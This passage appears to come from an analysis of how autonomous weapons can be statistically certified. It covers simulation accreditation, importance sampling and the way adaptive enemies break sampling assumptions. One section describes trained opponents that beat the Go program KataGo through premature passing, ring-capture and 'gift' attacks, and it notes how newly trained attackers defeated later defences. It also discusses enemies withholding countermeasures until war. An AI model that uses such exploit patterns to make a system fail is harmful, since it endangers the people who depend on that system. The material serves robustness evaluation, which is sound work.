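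Road researchers can compare their predictions with actual crashes, but too few weapon disasters have been recorded for testers to do the same. They could at least fit the curve to scores between 80 and 90 and see whether it predicts how many aircraft score above 90. They would know not to use a curve that failed this test, but even if it passed, they would still have to assume that it continued up to 100 and that no disaster would come from a cause the score does not measure.

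## Accrediting simulation to stand in for live trials

A computer can simulate 30,000 engagements overnight without firing a missile, so most programmes could easily run enough trials to satisfy the rule of three if simulated trials counted as much as live ones. How much they count depends on how well the simulation matches reality, and the US military has an official procedure for judging that.

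### Verification, validation and accreditation

In September 2024, the Department of Defense (DoD) revised Instruction 5000.61, its general rules on simulation. The instruction (DoD, 2024) uses "verification" much as weapons testers do, but validating a simulation means determining how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the simulation is acceptable for that use.

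Suppose engineers simulate a munition's camera, using a formula for how haze dims an image. They verify the simulation by confirming that the code calculates the formula correctly, and validate it by comparing simulated images with photographs taken in real haze. An official might then accredit the simulation for estimating how often the munition mistakes buses for armoured vehicles in daylight. That accreditation would not cover night attacks, because nobody has compared simulated night images with real ones.

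In December, DoD (2024) issued a more detailed manual, 5000.102, which applies when simulation results replace live data in operational testing. It makes the simulation's manager responsible for verification and validation. The operational test agency, which runs a service's operational tests, decides whether to accredit the simulation. DOT&E reviews the validation plans and independently analyses the results for the programmes it oversees. The developer therefore does not make the final decision, although the programme pays for most of the evidence and manages its collection.

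The test agency must set its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. The manual gives no figure for this, just as Directive 3000.09 gives none for failure rates. Testers then compare the simulation with live data from as many relevant conditions as possible. They must not validate it with data that engineers used to build or fit it. This rule is sensible because a model with enough adjustable settings can reproduce 20 past flights perfectly and still get the next one wrong.

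The DoD manual also distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from constant errors and does not shrink. For example, if a simulated camera performs slightly better than the real one, every simulated run will contain that error.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The operational test of the F-35, a crewed fighter, is a well-documented case of simulation replacing live trials. In the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at a naval air station in Maryland, pilots fly a digital model of the aircraft against simulated enemies. Testers needed the JSE for 64 trials with dense, modern enemy defences that no open-air range could provide.

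The government took over the project from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, in 2015 and expected to finish it in 2017. The completion date then slipped by nearly a year every year for six years, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2021 review, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. Three outside research institutes concluded in May 2021 that the project needed more money and staff.

To validate the JSE, analysts compared it with data from real flights. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which had been one of the three reviewers, describes comparing the aircraft's individual systems and its sensor fusion, the software that combines what the sensors detect (GTRI, 2022). By October 2022 the accreditation authority rated 74% of the evidence packages on individual components as likely to pass, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2022. The team was still checking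 whether the models worked correctly together. The 64 trials were 42% of the mission trials the test required, so the programme could not leave them out.

According to DOT&E's fiscal 2023 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the F-35 executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The simulation still had 65 known deficiencies, some in its models of the F-35 and of enemy weapons. DOT&E examined the measures for coping with them and judged that the testing would be adequate. Pilots completed the last of the 64 trials on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

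The 65 deficiencies were shortfalls against a list of requirements, and some may have had no effect on these trials. The head of DOT&E wrote in its *2024 Annual Report* that the JSE had made adequate testing of the F-35 possible. Outsiders cannot check this judgment, because the public review gives only the general areas of the deficiencies. The officials were also under some pressure to accredit the simulator, since refusing would have further delayed a test that was already years late.

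After eight years of preparation, the trials took less than a month, so nearly all the effort went into building and validating the simulation. The accreditation applied to only one configuration of the aircraft. DOT&E (2024) reported that testers did not use the JSE for two later software versions because it was neither configured nor accredited for them. Engineers began adding a newer version in August 2024. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 review, *F-35 Lightning II*, gives the target for accreditation as early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Frequent software updates are therefore a problem for simulated trials as well as live ones.

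Even a perfect simulation could not have shown much about rare errors in 64 trials. If there had been no catastrophic engagement errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would still have been 4.6%. The trials were meant to test whether the F-35 could carry out its missions, and accreditation for that purpose does not make the JSE suitable for estimating an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

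Validation data can be missing for the cases that matter most, as happened with Patriot. In its review of fiscal 2017, DOT&E was still asking the Army to validate its models and simulations by flight-testing Patriot against a target that represented an anti-radiation missile. Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for this type of missile in 2003.

### Making rare failures common

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate by simulation is plain sampling, in which testers draw situations at random from the operating distribution (the situations a weapon meets and the probability of each) and count the failures. The rule of three applies as it does to live trials, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in a million takes 3 million. At a minute per run, 100 computers would finish 30,000 runs in five hours and 3 million in three weeks.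 A simulation with human pilots, such as the JSE, runs at the speed of a real engagement, so even 30,000 runs could take years.

Importance sampling can measure a failure rate with far fewer runs. Testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they would really occur, then give each failure a weight that corrects for this. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in the operating distribution and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

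weight of a failure in situation x = p(x) / q(x)

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures / number of runs

The estimate is right on average because, when testers simulate a situation 500 times as often as it would occur in real use, each of those runs counts 1/500 as much.

Suppose a munition mistakenly attacks buses only when low sun dazzles its camera. This glare occurs in 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the munition then errs 1 time in 10, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, testers would see one failure on average and would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

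If testers simulate glare in half of the 10,000 runs, they will see about 500 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 5.3 million runs to be as precise.

The 5,000 runs without glare are still an ordinary test. If none of them ends in a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6 in 10,000 on the failure rate without glare, which is six times the rate the testers have just measured precisely. Importance sampling is very good at measuring kinds of failure that testers already suspect, but it does not help them rule out kinds they have not thought of.

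Testers also need a way to find dangerous situations. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failures, using records from earlier, weaker versions of the AI agent they were testing. Choosing tests with its predictions found crashes by a simulated car in 198 times fewer runs than random testing, in the median case. For the simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes, the method found a fall in about 33.

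Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding a first failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the method needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car (14 times fewer), and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer). The method can miss failures that look nothing like those of the earlier versions.

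A newer method turns the weighted estimate into an upper confidence bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, first use a statistical model to find a region where failures seem to cluster. They draw a share α of the runs from that region and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), because even a situation outside the region still comes up at least 1 − α times as often as it would in reality. If N is the number of runs, V is the variance of the weighted results and β is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong, then

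upper bound = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

The square-root term allows for chance variation in the failures testers have seen. The final term is a safety margin that remains even if they have seen none.

Dietrich and colleagues tried this on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, with β at one in a million, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The new bound was closer to the true rate of about 1.37%, but failures at that rate, about 1 in 73 runs, are not rare.

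For rarer failures, the final term becomes a problem. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6W/N, whatever the failure rate. The following figures apply the formula to the munition, with glare in half the runs and an average number of failures:

| Simulated runs | 95% bound from importance sampling | 95% bound from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,400 | 1 in 8,500 |
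| 10 million | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 9,500 |

With 10,000 runs, plain sampling gives the better bound, even though its estimate is much less precise. A sharper formula might narrow the gap, but any valid formula would have to allow for about 6 failures in 10,000 encounters without glare, unless testers had other evidence about those encounters. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for measuring how bad a known weakness is.

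### Failures that the simulation misses

The failure rates discussed so far are those of the simulated weapon. DNV, which employs one of the new method's developers, cautions in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantee depends on the simulator reflecting the real system well enough.

In another of the method's test cases, Dietrich and colleagues began with a set of distances and speeds from which a car braking at 8 metres per second squared could avoid hitting the car ahead. When they simulated weaker braking, at 3 metres per second squared, 0.845% of those starting points led to a collision. A tester who kept the original braking figure would have seen no collisions, however many simulations they ran.

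To see what this means for a weapon, imagine running the real weapon and the simulated one in the same situation. Whenever the real weapon fails, either the simulated one fails too or it does not, so

real failure rate = probability that both fail + probability that only the real weapon fails

The probability that both fail cannot be higher than the simulated weapon's own failure rate. Call the probability that only the real weapon fails the missed-failure rate. Then

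real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + missed-failure rate

More simulated runs give a more precise simulated failure rate but no information about the missed-failure rate. To measure that directly, testers need matched trials, in which they run a live trial and then simulate the same situation. If 100 matched trials, drawn at random from the operating distribution, show no missed failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the missed-failure rate. Even if the simulated weapon fails only once in a million runs, the upper limit on the real failure rate is still about 3%, and more simulated runs would not lower it.

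The simulation may have contributed nothing to that limit. If the weapon never failed in the 100 live trials, testers could have calculated the same 3% limit from those trials alone. They would need about 30,000 matched trials to show that the missed-failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, which is as many live trials as the simulation was supposed to replace.

Agreement between the simulation and live trials can also be weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. If the real weapon never fails in 100 trials, a program that printed "no failure" every time would match all 100 results.

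Testers can learn more from matched simulated and live trials if they compare measurements as well as whether the munition fired. Suppose it fires when its classifier gives an object a score of 100, and the simulated score is within two points of the real one in every matched trial. If buses usually score about 20 in both, it seems unlikely that a real bus would score 100 while the simulated bus scored much less. But estimating that probability requires an assumption about how often the two scores differ by far more than two points, which is as hard to check as the assumptions needed to extrapolate from near misses.

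### Lowering the limit without thousands of live trials

The DoD manual allows testers to use physical laws to extend live results to conditions without live data, provided that they understand the model's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. The strength of a radar echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance, so a radar model that is accurate at 20 and 40 kilometres will probably be accurate at 30. No comparable law predicts how a neural network will classify a bus with an unusual load on its roof.

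Engineers can often run the weapon's actual software inside the simulation, so they may not need to model the network. Only the software's inputs are then artificial, and the simulation's validity depends on whether the simulated images or radar signals are realistic enough to make the software behave as it would in the field.

Component tests can provide evidence about the missed-failure rate. The manual allows testers to break a model into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. If a failure can be missed only when the model of the camera, the weather or the vehicles is wrong in a way that matters, the missed-failure rate is at most the sum of the three models' error rates. This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, whereas multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is valid only if they fail independently.

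Testers could get the sum down to 1 in 10,000 by showing that each of the three models has an error rate of at most 1 in 30,000. They would need about 123,000 error-free tests per model to have 95% confidence that all three limits hold. An automated laboratory might photograph vehicles that many times, but few programmes could fly that many live trials. The laboratory tests would still have to cover the right mix of conditions. Testers would also have to check that the models work together, as the F-35 team did after validating its components.

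Testers can also concentrate matched trials on the conditions in which failures occur. Suppose they run 100 matched trials of the munition in glare and find no missed failures. The missed-failure rate in glare is then at most about 3%. Since glare affects only 1 encounter in 1,000, missed failures in glare add at most about 3 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. The munition would fail in about ten of the live trials, so testers would also learn whether the simulation can reproduce failures or just never predicts them.

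But these trials provide no evidence about the other 99.9% of encounters. Testers would need a good physical argument, component tests or many more live trials to cover those. They also have to know beforehand that glare is dangerous. If the engineers left glare out of the simulation, even billions of runs would not reveal the danger.

### Errors about physics and errors about the enemy

Live trials can correct some parts of a simulation much better than others. Instruction 5000.61 divides responsibility for them among several organisations:

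| Part of the simulation | Who is responsible for its accuracy | How well live trials can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons and forces | The service or agency they belong to | Well, because testers can use the real equipment |
| Terrain | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Well, wherever testers can go |
| Enemy equipment | Defense Intelligence Agency | Partly, if testers can capture or imitate it |
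| Enemy decisions | Defense Intelligence Agency | Hardly at all before a war |

If the simulated camera sees better in haze than the real one, testers can fly the real camera in haze, measure the difference and correct the model. They can then check the correction with data from new flights. Each round of trials should make the model more accurate, at least in the conditions the testers chose.

Enemy equipment is harder to model because testers seldom have it. The F-35's 64 trials moved into the JSE because open-air ranges did not have the latest enemy systems. For the same reason, testers could not validate the simulation by flying against those systems. The ranges did have emulators that imitate enemy radar signals, and intelligence agencies can supply measurements and sometimes captured equipment. Testers can use these sources to correct many errors about what enemy equipment can do.

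Live trials reveal much less about how the enemy will use jamming than about how jamming affects a munition. Suppose a simulation assumes that the enemy jams GPS in 5% of engagements, and that the munition makes a catastrophic error in 1 in 1,000 jammed engagements and never otherwise. The simulated catastrophic error rate is then 1 in 20,000 engagements. Jamming trials can test whether the 1 in 1,000 is right, but no trial on a US range can test the 5%. If the enemy jams every engagement, the error rate will be 20 times higher than simulated, even if every physical detail of the simulation is correct.

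Exercises in which US officers play the enemy may suggest tactics that the engineers had not considered, but the real enemy may not behave as US officers would in its place. Combat provides better evidence, but only after the weapon is in use, and an enemy looking for ways to make it fail may then change tactics.

An official could accredit a simulation for predicting how often a munition errs when jammed, but not how often it errs in a war. Intelligence analysts would supply a range of assumptions about jamming, and the officials approving the weapon would see a failure rate for each. These rates would be less convenient than a single figure, but they would show how much the result depended on assumptions about the enemy.

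### What simulation does well

Simulation is still worth paying for, because many of its uses do not require an exact failure rate. To find a fault, testers need only one simulated failure that turns out to be real. If the simulated munition attacks a bus in glare, they can fly a real munition without a warhead past a bus at sunset. If the real one makes the same mistake, engineers can fix it before anyone gets hurt. If it does not, the testers have used a few flights to find an error in the simulation.

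Testers can also simulate situations that are too dangerous or difficult to arrange live. They can put a simulated passenger airliner in front of a missile battery, or recreate the radar interference that helped lead a Patriot battery to shoot down an F-18. They can run hundreds of variations and see which ones lead the software to fire.

Comparing designs is easier than certifying one. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid, saved at different stages of training. In random testing, 36 never fell, so the researchers had no basis for choosing among them. With the failure predictor, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked by random testing. A ranking like this can be correct even if every simulated failure rate is too low, provided the simulation's errors affect all the designs about equally.

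Simulation is also useful after software updates, because engineers can rerun every situation that has caused a failure. In fiscal 2025 the F-35 programme's operational testers filed 17 reports of deficiencies in one software version, many of them in functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign that the programme had not done enough regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The programme had planned to rely more on simulation after the original test, but according to DOT&E it made no significant additions to its simulation facilities, and its developers fell back on flying, fixing and flying again.

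Official policy may be moving towards more simulation. In December 2025 GAO found that most of the Pentagon's test policies did not fully reflect the practices of leading companies, such as testing repeatedly during development and using digital twins (virtual copies of a product). The Pentagon agreed to require test plans that use digital twins, and in March 2026 it expected to revise the department-wide policies by the end of the year. These changes should help programmes find faults earlier. But digital twins don't justify cutting live trials, because engineers need live data to keep the twins accurate.

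Simulation is perhaps most valuable for choosing the conditions for the few live trials that a programme can afford. If testers chose 30 encounters at random for the munition with the glare problem, they would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing it attack a bus. If the simulation had led them to run all 30 in glare, the chance would be about 96%.

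## Why an adaptive opponent breaks the sampling assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is fixed, that the trials are independent, and that they come from the same mix of situations the weapon will meet in use. Bad weather can violate these assumptions by accident, but an adaptive opponent violates them by observing or inferring how the weapon behaves, then changing the situations the weapon meets in order to make it fail.

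### Changing the mix of situations

A weapon is more likely to fail in some situations than in others, and its overall failure rate is an average over all of them:

failure rate = sum over all situations x of P(x) × f(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting situation x, and f(x) is the probability of a catastrophic engagement error in that situation. Engineers determine f(x) when they design the weapon, but in a war the enemy determines part of P(x), so the failure rate can change overnight without any change to the weapon.

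Suppose a weapon always fails in one narrow set of situations, such as when a bus with a certain load on its roof approaches from a certain angle, and never fails otherwise. These situations make up one millionth of the test distribution. The weapon has a 97% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If it does, the testers report that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, which is correct because the true rate is 100 times lower. Over 10,000 engagements like those in the trials, the expected number of catastrophic errors is 0.01.

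Suppose the enemy discovers the weakness and manages to create the situations that trigger it in 1% of engagements. The expected number of errors over 10,000 engagements is then 100. The failure rate has risen 10,000-fold, from one in a million to one in 100. The testers made no mistake, but they put a limit on the average failure rate, and that limit doesn't hold when an enemy seeks out the worst case.

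A longer test might have helped, because 3 million trials would have given the testers a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and engineers could then have fixed the fault. But if the dangerous situations had made up only a billionth of the test distribution, the weapon would almost certainly have passed all 3 million trials. The enemy could still have caused 100 errors by creating those situations in 1% of engagements. The damage depends on how easily the enemy can find and create the situations, and their rarity in testing is only a rough guide to that.

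Demanding a low worst-case failure rate would not help. If testers describe a situation in complete detail, down to every pixel the camera receives, most software will respond the same way every time, so the failure rate f(x) in that situation is either 0 or 1. Any weapon with even one fault then has a worst-case failure rate of 100%. To show by trials alone that a weapon has no such fault, testers would have to try every possible situation.

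### Limits on how much the mix can change

Trials can still support a bound if something limits how much the enemy can change the mix. Let Q(x) be the probability of situation x in the war. If no situation becomes more than L times likelier than it was in the tests, then Q(x) ≤ L × P(x) for every x, and therefore

wartime failure rate ≤ L × failure rate in the test distribution

To show that the wartime rate is at most b, testers have to show that the test rate is at most b/L. By the rule of three, that takes about 3L/b clean trials:

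| Largest increase in any situation's probability (L) | Clean trials for a wartime limit of 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials for a wartime limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 10 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 30 million | 3 billion |
| 10,000 | 300 million | 30 billion |

At Ukraine's 9,000 drone flights a day, 3 billion trials would take about 900 years.

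The bound is pessimistic for an enemy who changes the mix of situations without knowing the weapon's faults, because such an enemy might just as easily make the dangerous situations rarer as more common. The failure rate rises by the full factor of L only if the enemy increases the frequency of exactly those situations in which the weapon fails, which an adaptive opponent tries to do.

Testers can work out the largest possible L for broad conditions, because no probability can exceed 1. The munition that errs one time in ten in glare meets glare in 1 in 1,000 test encounters, so the enemy can make glare at most 1,000 times more likely. If the enemy moves mostly at sunset, so that a third of all encounters involve glare, the munition's failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.

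The same reasoning gives no useful limit for narrow combinations of conditions. If all 95 trillion combinations of 20 factors were equally likely in testing, an enemy who could arrange one of them at will could make that combination up to 95 trillion times as likely.

To justify a smaller L, testers have to know what the enemy will not do, and they cannot know this about an unknown opponent. Records of earlier wars show how past enemies responded to past weapons, but the next enemy will choose its tactics after seeing this weapon, and will probably favour whatever makes it fail. Intelligence analysts may be able to estimate how many jammers a country owns, but they can hardly predict which combination of jamming, terrain and decoys its officers will discover next year. Testers could report that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 if L is at most 1,000, but no trial of the weapon can show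 whether L is that small.

Another approach is to limit the share of engagements that the enemy can arrange. Call this share s, and assume the worst, that the weapon fails in every one of them. Then

wartime failure rate ≤ (1 − s) × failure rate in the test distribution + s

This formula doesn't require anyone to predict which situations the enemy will choose. In the example of the bus, s is 1%, and the formula correctly gives a wartime rate of just over 1%. But more trials can reduce only the first term. For a 95% chance of no catastrophic error in 10,000 engagements, the failure rate must be at most about 5 in a million. Even if the weapon never failed in ordinary situations, its failure rate would exceed that limit if the enemy arranged more than about one engagement in 195,000.

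### Repeating whatever worked

In a war, the enemy learns from a weapon's first failure how to cause another, whereas a failure in one trial on a test range does not usually lead anyone to arrange a second.

Suppose a weapon fails by chance once in 10,000 engagements. The enemy knows nothing about its faults at first, but after seeing one failure can recreate the conditions that caused it in one of every ten later engagements. If failures were independent, there would be one on average over 10,000 engagements. With an enemy who learns, the average is about 370. There is still a 37% chance of no failures, because the first one may never happen. If it happens after 5,000 engagements, about 500 more will follow.

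Testers can account for correlation between trials that share a day or a range by reducing the effective sample size. This does not work for an adaptive opponent, because the correlation appears only once somebody is watching the weapon and trying to exploit its failures. Even if the 30,000 trials were independent, the engagements in the war could still be strongly correlated.

### Situations absent from the tests

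The enemy can also create situations that the tests never included, so that P(x) is zero and L is infinite. Even a small omission can matter. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode, the software reports its internal state to technicians and routinely fails at its normal job. The supplier's operating records will usually contain no examples of this mode. If a new user's inputs match those records except that the combination occasionally turns up, the software will occasionally fail despite its excellent record. A malicious insider who knew the combination could make it fail almost continually.

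A neural network can respond strangely to images unlike any in its training data, and an enemy can create such images with paint, netting, heaters or a new kind of jammer. Few weapons are likely to have a specific input that makes them attack a school, but a million trials with ordinary vehicles provide little direct evidence about how a classifier will respond to a vehicle painted to confuse it.

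Having a team play the enemy during testing is a good way to find such faults, but it does not measure how often the weapon will fail in war. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, note that the failure rate in such a test depends on the attackers' knowledge, strategy and budget. They are writing about AI products, but the point applies equally to weapons. If the team fools a weapon in ten of 100 attempts, its failure rate in use may be lower than 10%, because most engagements may involve no such trick. Even if the team never fools the weapon, a more inventive enemy might.

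### A countermeasure withheld until war

An enemy that finds a weakness in an autonomous weapon during peacetime has a good reason not to exploit it yet. If it did so in a border incident, the weapon's developer might notice the fault and fix it. By waiting, the enemy can exploit the weakness against the whole force at once. Armed forces already hold back some radar and jamming settings in this way, which the US military calls "wartime reserve modes".

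Suppose the weapon's failure rate is p until the enemy uses the countermeasure and v afterwards. If H engagements take place after that, then

extra expected errors = H × (v − p)

Suppose a weapon's failure rate is p = 1 in 10,000 before the enemy uses a countermeasure and v = 1 in 100 afterward. Over 10,000 engagements under the countermeasure, the expected number of errors is 100, which is 99 more than at the earlier rate. No earlier trial could have revealed the extra errors, because until the enemy acts, the weapon behaves exactly as if the countermeasure did not exist. More trials would have given a more precise estimate of p but no information about v. Even if engineers had reduced p to zero, the expected total would still have been 100.

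Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that changing the statistical test cannot remove this risk if the opponent behaves normally until certification and nobody inspects the system afterwards. The defender can still reduce H by monitoring the weapon after fielding and stopping its use when errors appear.

### KataGo's record in ordinary play and against trained opponents

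The board game Go provides some of the best evidence of how large the gap between average and worst-case performance can be in a real system. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human when it has time to search ahead. A program that learns by playing millions of games always faces an opponent trying to beat it, so Go might seem an unusually safe setting.

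Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These opponents played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query its neural network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

The first opponent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, or about three weeks on a single graphics processor of the time. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points.

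The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new opponent, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The new opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo made 4,096 search steps before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the opponent still won 1,007 of 1,052 games. Against the unpatched version, it won 72% of games even when KataGo made 10 million search steps per move.

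Both opponents are weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat them. They still beat KataGo, which beats the best professionals and would presumably beat those amateurs easily. No series of games against strong players would have revealed this weakness. If KataGo had won 10,000 games in a row against professionals, the rule of three would have given a correct upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its loss rate against them. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo would still have lost about 97% of its games against the ring attack.

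Human experts also learned the attack and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Even if an enemy needed powerful computers to find a similar weakness in a weapon, it might then need only a page of instructions to exploit it.

### Later defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with ring-shaped groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against the attacker. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way. The researchers then trained new opponents against each defended program:

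| Defence | Games lost to the original or earlier attackers | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring-shaped positions | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

(The last column is for 65,536 search steps per move.)

The first two defences stopped the attacks that their designers knew about, so a tester who had used only those attacks would have concluded that the defences worked very well. But the new attackers beat them, using far less computing than the programs they defeated. The researchers retrained the original attacker with 8% of the computing that went into the first defence, which raised its win rate from zero to 92%. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games when KataGo made 512 search steps per move,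 which is enough for superhuman play.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People who understand the idea find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo apparently learned each one without learning what they had in common. Weapon developers could have the same trouble if they respond to each battlefield failure by retraining the classifier on pictures of it.

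The vision transformer result also matters for weapons that rely on two different recognisers. Tseng and colleagues had suspected that the older type of network caused the weakness. When vision transformers showed the same weakness, they concluded that the training method was a more likely cause. Two recognisers with different designs could therefore share a fault if their developers trained them in the same way.

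The defences made KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, reports that one attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 search steps per move but 27% at 65,536. After the nine rounds of training, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps but 4% at 4,096. During those rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, though nobody knows how many that would take.

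More recent work is encouraging but has not settled the question. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined the two types of network in one program. On 24 existing games from the original attacker, this reduced the known ring attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. However, earlier defences had also done well against old attacks before new ones beat them.

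*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a similar gap in a computer card game. Agents that were closely matched when they played each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The researchers ran this test only once for each defence, so chance may have affected the size of the gap. But if two weapons differed in the same way, an ordinary comparison would give a buyer no reason to prefer the more robust one.

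Attacking a weapon would be harder than attacking KataGo in some ways and easier in others. The Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of a program that never changed, whereas an enemy gets few free engagements with a weapon, and the weapon's developer may update the software in the meantime. But an enemy can put almost anything in front of a weapon's camera, while a Go player can only place a stone or pass. KataGo is also much better at Go than people are, and no one has shown that software is much better than people at recognizing targets in war. The Go experiments show that a system with an excellent average record can still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit in most attempts, though they don't establish how likely a particular weapon is to have one.

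### What real opponents know and want

The best-known battlefield example is Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. In 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10% did some months later. The assessments blamed Russian jamming, but cautioned that the exact rate is unclear because Ukraine fired far fewer shells in the later period and many landed unobserved. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress of a steeper fall, from 70% to 6% in six weeks, according to Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). The side using a weapon can adapt too. American JDAM guided bombs lost accuracy within weeks of their arrival and became more resistant to jamming after an upgrade in May 2023, but their accuracy fell to a new low in July. Russia's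 own guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). These weapons fly to coordinates that people have chosen, and a miss is not usually a catastrophic engagement error. But the Excalibur figures suggest that a rate from the first weeks of a war can be badly out of date within months.

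Defenders of trial-based limits can reply that real enemies have little knowledge and little time. An enemy trying situations at random would need about a million attempts to find a fault that affects one situation in a million. Many wars would end before the enemy made that many attempts, and a weapon that operates for only a few hours gives the enemy almost no chance to learn.

This is a good reason not to assume that every enemy will find every fault, but an enemy need not search at random. Enemies recover crashed and unexploded weapons, and an enemy with a copy of the weapon's software could train a failure predictor like the one Uesato and colleagues built for testers. Even a copy of a different system may help a little, since the original ring attacker won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer without training against it.

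A weakness can add substantial risk even when the enemy is unlikely to discover it. In the example of the bus, suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that the enemy will both find the weakness and exploit it. The expected number of errors over 10,000 engagements is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1. This is roughly 100 times the 0.01 that the test distribution implies. Nearly all of it depends on the 1% estimate, which is the official's judgement about the enemy and not a result of the trials.

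A second reply is that enemies usually want a weapon to miss. Russian troops jammed Excalibur to protect their guns and vehicles, and a shell that landed in an empty field served that purpose. If a munition breaks off its attack when it detects jamming, the jamming may even reduce catastrophic errors.

A countermeasure meant to make weapons miss can cause worse errors. On 2 December 2026, Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that electronic warfare in Kyiv had limited what Russian drones could do and forced them to select targets with their on-board systems, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). The defenders presumably wanted the drones to hit nothing, but a drone that chooses its own target over a city may hit something that nobody intended. Jammed JDAMs missed by 65 feet to about three-quarters of a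 mile, and in a town they could easily hit a different building.

Disguise can have a similar effect. An army may disguise its tanks as lorries so that the enemy's weapon will ignore them. If the enemy responds by making the weapon more likely to fire at lorries, civilian drivers will be in more danger, although neither side set out to kill them.

The third reply is that an enemy who causes an error may be the one who suffers from it. A government will not normally trick a munition into hitting one of its own schools, because it would be killing its own citizens' children. This seems right for most governments most of the time, so a failure rate from trials is probably a better guide to some kinds of error than to others.

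Friendly fire is the clearest example of a catastrophic error that an enemy would welcome. An enemy that could make an air-defence battery shoot down a friendly aircraft would destroy an expensive target at almost no cost. It might also lead commanders to restrict the battery's use, as they did after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003. As far as anyone knows, Iraq did not cause either shootdown, but an enemy that learned to create false missile tracks would have good reason to try to cause one.

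An enemy might also want civilian deaths if they would hurt the other side politically. A force that is losing could gain more from a massacre that breaks up the opposing coalition than from saving a few tanks. The temptation is probably greatest for an armed group fighting among people it does not regard as its own. Such a group could draw a strike onto civilians without understanding the weapon's software, by parking a real armoured vehicle beside a crowded clinic.

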